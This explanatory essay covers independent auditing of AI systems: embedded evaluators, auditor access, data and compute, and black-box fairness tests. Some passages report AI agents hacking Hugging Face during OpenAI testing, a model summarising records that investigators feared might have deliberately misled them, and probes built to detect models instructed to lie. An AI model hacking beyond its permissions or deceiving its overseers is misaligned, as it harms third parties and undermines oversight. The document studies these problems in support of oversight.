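Frontier models make the shortage worse. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that every kind of specialist who builds a model needs a counterpart among the auditors, or nobody can audit that specialist's share of the work. By that standard, a team without a training-data specialist couldn't audit the choice of data. Barnes names hiring researchers and engineers as the main limit on METR's work, and METR has to compete with rapidly rising pay at AI companies.

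The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) also notes that few outside organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely. The Forum, whose members develop these models, concludes that outside assessment can complement a company's internal safety work and governance but not replace it, because internal teams know their systems and how they built them.

This seems right about who should find and fix most faults. An outside team that visits for a few weeks can't take over the daily work of safety, and a company shouldn't be able to blame its auditor for a fault its own engineers missed. But the same report also lets developers decide when and how deeply to involve assessors, based on what they expect to be most useful. Developers' expertise doesn't justify that much control. A hospital's surgeons also know their patients best, but few people would let them decide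 when an inspector may visit.

### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Outsiders would need a way to verify a slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Anthropic immediately committed to the plan, and Amodei asked governments to require it of other companies.

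The argument for embedding evaluators in AI companies is that outsiders miss things when they work from documents. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Embedded evaluators can ask about experiments left out of the report and watch how a company trains and uses a model months before its release. Outsiders have already done some work of this kind, as when METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident at OpenAI.

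Chiodo agrees that auditors mainly need access to people. In his experience, having a million documents is as useless as having none. But he calls Amodei's view of the task "extremely naive", arguing that evaluators who get a badge and a desk and go to the staff drinks on Fridays come to see the staff almost as friends and find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

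Amodei's precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. That history partly supports his critics, because a 2009 review by the finance professor David Beim found that supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York were too deferential to the banks they oversaw. Bank supervisors also have legal powers, which METR lacks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. Gyges also cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. The rules for accountants would disqualify an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit.

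The other dispute is over redaction. Amodei reserved the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from the evaluators' reports, but not findings because they were unfavourable. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves this right in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects redactions to be a political and commercial matter, not a technical one. A complete ban on redaction would be hard to defend, since a report might contain details that help someone steal a model. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted version and giving the full text to the board, the executives and in some cases a regulator. Someone outside the company could then judge whether the redactions were justified.

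Anthropic's terms for evaluators have become more generous. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto publication when METR reviewed part of its August 2026 risk report. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team and set out conditions for independence, such as holding no equity in the company. It also named two other evaluators, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

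Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and internal tools. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic gave up its veto and limited redactions to narrow categories defined in advance, such as customer data and model architectures. He also reported that METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, an AI company that has discussed becoming an evaluator for Anthropic, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

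The first large result came on 5 November, after METR had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The study involved some fifteen interviews and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used free tokens.

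METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but disagreed with the company by suggesting that the models might already have crossed its early warning threshold. After eleven weeks at Anthropic, the evaluators were evidently still willing to contradict it publicly, although capture would more likely develop over years.

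METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. It described Anthropic's right to redact as covering "any non-public information", which is much broader than the narrow categories announced in October. The difference may be because the work began in August, before that announcement. Readers have to trust METR on what the missing evidence showed.

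*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for a future law. A law could prevent a company from removing its evaluators, which would address Gyges's point about revocable authority. It could also have a public body choose them and move them to another company every few years, before social ties with staff have much time to weaken their independence.

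## What auditors need: access, data and computing power

Even an independent auditor can miss a serious fault if the company shows too little of the system. Most arguments about this concern access to the model itself, but auditors also need enough data to tell a real difference from chance, and enough computing power to run their tests and analyse the results.

### From outputs to staff

A neural network, the type of model behind chatbots and many scoring tools, passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, its activations, and the last layer produces a score that the software converts into an answer. Engineers call the layers in between hidden layers. An auditor might see only the answer, or much more:

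| Access | What the auditor gets | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Answers to inputs the auditor chooses | Does the tool select women less often than men? |
| Scores | The number behind each answer, such as a probability | How close did a rejected applicant come to the cut-off? |
| Activations | The values in some or all hidden layers | Does the answer the company reported belong to the input the auditor sent? |
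| Weights | The whole model, which the auditor can take apart and train further | Could a thief bring out a dangerous ability with a little extra training? |
| Training data | The examples the model learned from | Had the model already seen the test questions? |
| Documents and code | Design records, internal test results, plans for use | Did the company know about the fault? |
| Staff | Interviews with people who built or approved the system | Who decided that the fault was acceptable, and why? |

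More access to the model doesn't give an auditor the items in the last three rows. An auditor with all of a chatbot's weights still can't tell whether the company released it despite a fault its own testers had found. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats access to data, code and documents as a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. It calls partial access to a model's internals "grey-box" access.

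### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access and limited documentation are not enough for a rigorous audit. As far as was publicly known when they wrote, outside audits of the leading models had relied on these.

Their main reason is that there are too many possible inputs to try them all. The auditor has to guess which ones matter, and may never find a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the safeguards) or a backdoor (a trigger that sets off bad behaviour). An auditor with the weights can calculate gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the output. A program can then use the gradients to search for inputs that produce a harmful result, which is usually much faster than guessing.

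Black-box access also hides which part of a system is responsible for an answer. A chatbot may refuse a dangerous request because a separate filter blocked it, even though the model itself would have complied. An auditor who sees only the refusal can't tell how much it depends on the filter. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further, can reveal abilities the model doesn't normally display. A developer who knows the test questions can adjust the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

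Casper and colleagues list 15 things an auditor might want to do with a system. Black-box access allows four of them, all based on sending inputs. Full white-box access allows 11, and the remaining four need data, code or documents.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) are more favourable to black-box access than Casper and colleagues. They call it the minimum for an informative audit because it provides concrete evidence about the system under audit. Black-box tests also work on any type of model, are easy to repeat and expose fewer secrets. Cen and Alur do not specify when an auditor needs more access, so the disagreement is partly one of emphasis. But they write that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. That is true only if the company gives the auditor the same system as everyone else and the model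 behaves the same way under test.

### Why companies refuse

Companies worry most about trade secrets. A rival that obtained a model's weights would have the product, and the company could not take it back. Even ordinary queries carry some risk, because researchers have used them to extract training data and work out characteristics of a model. Training data and logs may also contain personal information.

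Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to competitors. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For instance, a new training method might be valuable to a rival and also make a model harder to control.

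Companies have also argued that auditors do not need deeper access. While lobbying the European Union over the AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. It is plausible for performance in the narrow sense, but the hospital software predicted costs well and was still biased. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace that bias to the choice of target because they had the target and the inputs as well as the scores.

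### Three resources, three audits

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how much each kind of access helps, which neither side of this argument had done. It simulates audits in which the right answer is already known. The simulations vary the auditor's access to the model, the amount of data and the computing power, and record how well the audit went with each combination.

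The researchers used a small neural network, called a probe, as the auditor. They gave it all the information available to the auditor and trained it on labelled examples to give a verdict. They measured computing power by the probe's size, counted in adjustable numbers. They ran each combination of resources 64 times to separate the effect of the resources from chance.

| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lies |
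|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How large is the gap between two groups' average predictions? | Has the developer swapped in the answer to some other input? | Did the language model lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 replies per model |
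| Probe size | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Measure | Average error of the estimate | AUROC | AUROC |

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, in this case two. The letters and numbers after the language models' names give their size in billions of weights. AUROC measures how well a detector separates two kinds of case, such as lies and honest replies. In that example, it is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

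**Fairness.** The researchers trained each classifier on its own artificial data, and rewarded or penalised a gap between the groups so that the classifiers ranged from fair to very unfair. The probe then estimated the demographic parity gap. On a scale from 0 to 1, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. Access to the classifier's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

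This makes sense, because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. An auditor who simply subtracts one group's selection rate from the other's has a standard error of:

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the selection rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people tested. With rates near 50% and 50 people in each group, the standard error is 0.10, which is larger than many gaps an audit should detect. With 5,000 people in each group, it is 0.01. Inspecting the model's hidden layers does not increase the sample size.

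In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer receives the auditor's query, runs the model on a different input and reports that result. To make the false response plausible, the researchers picked a similar input that reversed the model's decision but kept its confidence about the same. A probe given only yes-or-no answers scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Either answer is believable for any single applicant, so the answer alone does not reveal the switch.

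Adding the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle one almost nothing, and the one nearest the input another 0.05, perhaps because it keeps details of the input that later layers discard. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data made little difference. Even with all these gains, the AUROC averaged only about 0.69, so an auditor who could see every layer would still often have been wrong. The simulated developer also passed on the real activations for the substituted input. Goyal and colleagues expect activations from many layers to be harder to fake than a single answer, but they did not test a developer who tried to fake them.

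To test lie detection in language models, the researchers used Liars' Bench, an existing collection of replies. They trained the probes on cases in which the model knew whether a statement was true and had been told either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probes saw the user's question and the reply but not the instruction. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, while each layer further from the output added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger raised the AUROC by at most 0.035.

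The averages hide large differences between models. Probes using only the text of the reply scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, and full access added 0.08 on Gemma and 0.21 on Mistral. A regulator that based its access rule on tests of Gemma alone would require too little access to Mistral.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that weren't in their training data, such as a model denying that it knows something because the user has announced a harmful purpose. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC was 0.99 on familiar kinds of lies and 0.67 on new ones. More training data often made results on new kinds slightly worse, and more access did too for some types, possibly because the probes had learned features specific to one kind of lie. An auditor seldom knows in advance how a model will lie, so 0.67 is probably the better guide to how such a detector would perform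 in a real audit.

### The exchange rate between resources

Goyal and colleagues suggest that an auditor who lacks one resource may be able to compensate with another. They plot the results on a chart like a contour map, where each line joins combinations of resources that give an equally good audit. If a line runs from much access and little data to little access and much data, its slope shows the rate at which one can replace the other. If it runs parallel to one axis, more of that resource doesn't improve the audit.

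For lie detection, averaged over the four models, the figures are roughly:

| | 100 replies | 3,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Access to one hidden layer is therefore worth slightly more than 2,900 extra replies. On Mistral, however, more data could make up for the missing layers. In the fairness task, an auditor could give up access to the hidden layers in exchange for more queries with little loss. In the manipulation task, an auditor who sees only the final answers can't compensate with more queries, because no amount of data or computing power brought the probe above chance.

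This gives companies and auditors room to negotiate. A company that won't show its model's internals could offer a fairness auditor unlimited queries, and the auditor would have good reason to accept. Goyal and colleagues recommend that auditing rules specify the access, data and computing power required for each audit purpose, since current proposals tend to specify only access.

The actual rates shouldn't go into a contract, though. The small classifiers had five inputs and learned from artificial data, and the language models came from a single benchmark. The contour charts show the best of the 64 runs, chosen by its score on the test data, but a real auditor doesn't have the right answers needed to make that choice. On the other hand, a better-designed probe might do more with the same resources. The size of a probe is also a poor measure of how much computing power an auditor needs,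 since most of it may be used to run the audited model and analyse its outputs.

### Reduced, blurred and invented data

An auditor with plenty of data can still get the wrong answer if the company has altered it, even for a good reason such as privacy. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated this with two public datasets. One covers 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia, and a model predicted who would reoffend within three years. The other covers 221,702 people on low incomes in New York State, and a model predicted who had public health insurance. The researchers measured the gap between racial groups with the full audit data, then measured the gap again after reducing or altering the data. They also made versions of the data with a large gap by reassigning people between the groups.

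They compared three forms of release, all of which have occurred in practice:

| Release | What the auditor does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Summary tables of right and wrong decisions for each group | Calculates the gap from the totals | Investigation of a Dutch childcare benefit algorithm, 2021 |
| Individual records, with the model's predictions or the means to obtain them | Calculates the gap and looks for its causes | ProPublica's study of COMPAS, 2016 |
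| Individual records without predictions | Builds a copy of the model and audits the copy | Similar to a study of a French benefit-fraud model, 2023 |

Summary tables performed best, even with differential privacy, which adds random noise to each total so that nobody can work out whether a particular person is in the data. A setting called ε controls how strong the protection is, and the noise here averages 1/ε people per total. At ε = 0.05, each total is off by about 20 people on average, and estimates were reliable with more than 5,000 records. The same error matters more in a smaller table, so 1,000 records needed ε of about 0.5, or noise of about two people. The Dutch tables were enough to serve as evidence of indirect discrimination in proceedings against the government, although an auditor can't use such tables to find out why a gap exists.

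Individual records allow deeper analysis but are easier to distort. In one parole test, the model put Black people at a disadvantage of 7 percentage points, but more than 10% of the samples of 1,000 people, and 25% of the samples of 500, showed a disadvantage for White people instead. Large gaps rarely reversed, though estimates from small samples could still get their size wrong.

Companies may also remove some of the model's inputs from the records. This does no harm if the records already contain the model's predictions. But if the auditor has to run the model on the reduced records, one missing important input can hide a large gap between groups, and the auditor may not know that anything is missing. Missing values in one group's records can also distort the estimates. When the researchers deleted 1% of the disadvantaged group's values for the five most important inputs, only 72% of the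 estimates stayed within the range that the full data gave. For auditors working with a copy of the model, the figure was 25%.

Synthetic data gave the worst results. To make it, a program learns the patterns in the real records and generates fictional ones that resemble them, so the company can hand over individual records without exposing anyone. All four programs tested understated the gap. One of them, PrivBayes, produced data that made the model appear to treat people equally, however biased it was. A company could share synthetic records in good faith and receive a clean report for a discriminatory system. Companies and advisers already promote synthetic data for audits, so an auditor who receives individual records should ask whether they are synthetic.

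Zaccour and colleagues tested one fairly simple task, measuring gaps between groups in yes-or-no decisions. Harder audits may tolerate less damage to the data. Each simulation also applied one problem at a time, whereas a real dataset might be small, incomplete and missing several inputs at once.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research for an independent analysis, as reported in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). No law or standard set the terms, so the two sides negotiated them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they received:

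| Resource | Terms |
|---|---|
| People | Three investigators, who questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth |
| Time | Six days on the premises, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August |
| Model | GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a minor part in the incident, but not the main model involved |
| Data | About 1,300 records of agents' actions with their full written reasoning, and the messages they had exchanged; more on request |
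| Computing power | Free use of GPT-5.6 Sol worth about $400,000 |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information, except a general description of the scope and terms |

The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions about the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Six of them were close to questions METR had already published for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed. The investigators could not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or whether its planned remedies were adequate. An auditor would need to answer those questions to judge the company, so the work was closer to an expert reconstruction of events than to an audit.

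OpenAI said that the main model was unavailable to its own researchers too, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. Without access, the investigators couldn't change a detail of the situation to see whether the model would behave differently, so they had to rely on records of what it had already done.

OpenAI gave the investigators better records with each visit. The original plan was for a single two-day visit, and OpenAI at first provided about 285 records its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied nearly all the relevant records. The investigators write that this greatly strengthened their report. If an agreement had fixed the data at the start, they would have had only a sample chosen by OpenAI.

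Computing power also affected the quality of the work. Many records ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. The model made mistakes that the investigators sometimes didn't notice for a while, and it often accepted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading. The investigators could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. More time, or a model from another developer, would have made them less dependent on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was itself involved in the incident.

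Wijk and colleagues state at the start of their report that, apart from the redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. The marked redactions include some quantities and details of method. OpenAI also limited the report to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. Their private report to the company had contained more than 100, so they paraphrased the others. Readers can't check a paraphrase against the original wording, which matters when the question is what an agent intended.

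The terms may also have weakened the report in ways that the redaction marks don't show. The investigators disclose that they knew a harsh experience might deter companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. They took no payment, but METR needs good relations with AI companies to do such work at all.

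Readers on the forum LessWrong were divided over *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. Some called the team too small and the scope too narrow, and one argued that a report should not be called independent if the company can redact it and refuse access next time. Another pointed out that OpenAI had let the investigators return when the first data proved insufficient. Both points are fair, and both reflect OpenAI's control over the investigators' access.

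The terms were still better than some earlier ones. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's tests of whether criminals could make its gpt-oss model dangerous by fine-tuning it, a nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its post to OpenAI for review and approval.

### Sharing secrets safely

Companies in other industries routinely show confidential information to outsiders. Brundage and colleagues cite financial auditors, potential buyers of a company, security testers and product-testing laboratories. AI companies can use many of the same arrangements.

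The most useful kind of access for examining a model is probably what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access. The model stays on the company's computers, and the auditor sends programs to run on it and receives the results. The auditor can study activations, calculate gradients and fine-tune the model. Of the 11 activities that full white-box access allows, the auditor loses only the ability to copy the weights. The company has to build and maintain the software for this, and check that nobody can reconstruct the weights from the results.

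Documents are easier to protect on the company's premises. Auditors can read them in a secure room on a machine that the company controls, and leave with only their notes. For the most sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest admitting a few members of the audit team under a strict nondisclosure agreement. The rest of the team then has to trust their account, so it would be sensible to send at least two people and let them record any disagreement.

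Brundage and colleagues also propose that an AI model read material too sensitive to share and give the auditors a summary or analysis. At OpenAI, the investigators found errors in such summaries, but they could look at the originals. An auditor who can't would need other evidence that the summaries are accurate, such as trials on documents that both sides can read. Cryptographic proofs, which can show that a calculation is correct without revealing the model, may eventually reduce how much auditors have to take on trust.

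Reuters reported that the companies and evaluators were discussing whether employees should observe embedded teams at work, and whether to bar evaluators at one company from working at another at the same time. Such a ban is a reasonable protection against leaks, but it would reduce an already small supply of qualified people. Observers seem harder to justify in interviews, because employees may be reluctant to criticise the company in front of a colleague.

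The results of Zaccour and colleagues support giving the public and auditors different access to personal data. A company can publish summary tables with added noise and let auditors examine the real records in a secure setting. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly protects privacy mainly when auditors publish their results, so that the protection doesn't damage the data they work with.

Auditors can also vouch for material the public doesn't see. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, with access to more evidence than the published version contained. It concluded that Anthropic's stated reasons justified the redactions on balance, and that the public version marked them accurately. Readers therefore had METR's judgment of the redactions as well as Anthropic's, though they still had to trust METR.

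How much access companies will give auditors in practice is still unsettled. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September 2026 to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access for outside evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements OpenAI signed with four assessors in November but argues that they fall short of that pledge. Casper and colleagues recommend that auditors always publish what access they had and which methods they used. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether an auditor who reports no problems had the means to find any.

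## Testing a system from the outside

Auditors can learn a good deal about a system without the company's help. Anyone who can open an account, apply for a job or buy access to a model can send the system inputs and record the outputs, but working out what caused a result is harder.

*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) argues for testing systems systematically from the outside, because a single odd result can have many causes. It uses the case of SABRE, an American Airlines computer system that travel agents across the United States were using to book flights by the mid-1970s. Agents and rival airlines noticed that the first flight listed was often an American Airlines flight that took longer and cost more than the alternatives. The airline's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that the airline had built the system to favour its own flights, and in 1984 regulators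 required disclosure of the ranking criteria.

### The designs open to an outsider

Sandvig and his co-authors describe five audit designs. One of them, reading the source code, works only if the company publishes the code or is forced to disclose it. The table lists the other four, along with the matched test that researchers had long used on landlords and employers.

| Design | What the auditor does | What it isolates | What can confuse it |
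|---|---|---|---|
| Matched inputs | Sends inputs that differ in one trait | The effect of that trait on the output | A signal, such as a name, that conveys more than the trait |
| Scraping | Sends many queries by program and saves the results | What the system returns for a given query | Differences between the queries that the auditor did not control |
| Fake accounts ("sock puppets") | Programs accounts to behave in set ways | The effect of a user's behaviour or location | Robotic behaviour, and accounts the platform detects |
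| Donated data | Collects real users' results or histories | Nothing by itself, but it shows what people actually receive | Who volunteers, and how their habits differ |
| Hired testers | Pays people to carry out set tasks | The effect of the task or the tester's location | Differences between the testers' accounts |

Scraping is the most common way to test a system from the outside. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 audits of systems that affect the public and found that 30 used scraping, 16 recruited users, 12 used fake accounts and only four examined code. *WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024) reviewed 176 audits of online platforms. Scraping without a simulated user was still the most common method, used in 87 studies. Three quarters of the audits looked at content in English and none at content in Hindi, so the findings may not apply to people who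 use these platforms in languages other than English.

According to Bandy, a successful audit needs a system that affects the public, a suspected fault, a measure of that fault and a convincing baseline. The baseline is easy to overlook. If a search for pictures of an occupation returns few women, for example, an auditor needs to know how many women do that job. One audit in Bandy's review used US labour statistics as its baseline.

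### Gender Shades

Many audits of image software follow the example of *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial products that label the face in a photograph as male or female.

The existing sets of test photographs contained too few people with darker skin. One set, released by the US government, included 500 people, of whom only 22 (4.4%) were darker-skinned women. With a group that small, a measured error rate of 20% could be off by 17 percentage points in either direction.

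Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments had many women and, together, a wide range of skin tones. Three people labelled the photographs, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type, using a six-point medical scale. The researchers grouped the three lighter types together and the three darker types together. They used skin type rather than race because racial categories differ between countries and each covers many skin tones. They inferred gender from names, titles and appearance, and used only two gender categories because the products did.

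In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. These are the shares of faces that each product labelled with the wrong gender:

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
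| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Microsoft's overall error rate would not have shown a customer that the product misclassified one in five darker-skinned women. Results by gender alone or skin type alone would also have understated the problem, since the error rate was 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for all darker-skinned people.

This was not a matched test, so something other than skin type could have caused the errors. For instance, the European portraits tended to be sharper. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore analysed the South African portraits separately, because they were of good quality and included both lighter and darker skin. Microsoft's product mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in that set and nobody else, so image quality can't explain the whole gap. The researchers accept that facial shape, or the ways people present their gender, might explain part of it.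 An engineer repairing the product would need to know which of these contributed, but a buyer only needs to know that it fails for almost a quarter of one group.

The real error rates were probably higher, because official portraits are evenly lit and the subjects face the camera. The companies' later versions did better in a re-test.

### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs of CVs

Language models suit matched tests well, because an auditor can send the same CV twice with one change and the first version will not affect the model's answer to the second. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports a test of this kind on 14 models. The researchers wrote four pairs of candidates for each of about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black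 name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model played a hiring manager, saw one candidate at a time, and answered "yes" or "no" to whether it would offer a telephone interview.

If both candidates in a pair get the same answer, the pair does not contribute to the gap. The researchers therefore counted the pairs that split:

gap = (b − c) / N

Here b is the number of pairs in which only the White name got a yes, c is the number in which only the Black name did, and N is the total of 24,024 pairs. These are six of the 14 results:

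| Model | Only the White name | Only the Black name | Gap in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | +1.82 to +2.43 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | −0.87 to −0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | −3.50 to −2.51 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 926 | 1,016 | −0.37 | −0.73 to −0.01 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | −0.48 to +0.21 |
| GLM-5.1 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | −1.91 to −1.29 |

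The 95% interval shows the uncertainty. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true gap.

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by slightly more than the 1.6 points found among American employers in a large field experiment. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names and four showed no clear difference. Gao and colleagues see a reversal between generations of models, but the older generation includes only one model, so this is weak evidence of a general trend.

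The racial gaps are small under the four-fifths rule. GPT-3.5-turbo returned a yes for about 91% of candidates, which makes its impact ratio roughly 0.98, and even Llama's is about 0.93. In the same study's gender test, Claude 3 Haiku returned a yes for only a quarter of candidates, and its yes rate was 5.8 points higher for women. The impact ratio for men was therefore about 0.79, which would narrowly fail the rule.

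Names are an imperfect signal, because they also suggest income, education and citizenship. Auditors can add other signals, but then it's harder to tell which one mattered. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of 2,484 CVs, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate each candidate's salary. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82% on average. But the versions also differed in wording, such as "technical lead" for a man and "people manager" for a woman. The researchers then gave the male and female versions of 300 CVs the same wording and compared four models. A male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of the four when the model was prompted to act as an ordinary recruiter, and in one when it was prompted to act as a senior expert.

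Both studies tested GPT-4o-mini. It was 1.85 points more likely to invite women than men to interview, but its estimates of earnings were $899 higher for men. The studies used different cues and prompts, so they don't contradict each other, but an employer who had seen only one of them would misjudge the model's effect on women.

How an auditor presents the candidates also affects the result. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, had five newer models rank four applicants side by side. When the applications were identical apart from the names, the models returned a tie every time. They also returned a tie when only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed, so a tie does not prove racial fairness. When the applications varied in quality, being listed first raised a candidate's rank by 0.11 places on average, about as much as the largest effect of race. Auditors should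 therefore shuffle the order.

When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the scores of comparable applications, changing the instructions lowered the scores of Black applicants relative to White ones by only 0.01 points. They had nearly mistaken the effect for 0.32 points because the two groups had different applications in that part of the test.

### How many people to test

Suppose an auditor can't match the applicants and instead compares two separate groups of 200 people, with selection rates of 30% and 20%. The standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would vary by chance between samples, is √(0.3 × 0.7/200 + 0.2 × 0.8/200) = 0.043. The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of the 10-point gap, or about 8 points each way. The auditor can be fairly confident that a gap exists, but it could be anywhere from about 2 to 18 points. The impact ratio is 0.67, with an interval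 from about 0.47 to 0.94, so the auditor can't be sure that the tool fails the four-fifths rule.

The auditor was also a little lucky to find anything. If the true rates are 30% and 20%, more than a third of studies this size will miss the gap. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which they call 80% power. The number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

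Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates. The 1.96 keeps false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% power.

| Selection rates | Gap | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 20% | 10 points | about 290 |
| 30% and 25% | 5 points | about 1,250 |
| 30% and 28% | 2 points | about 8,000 |

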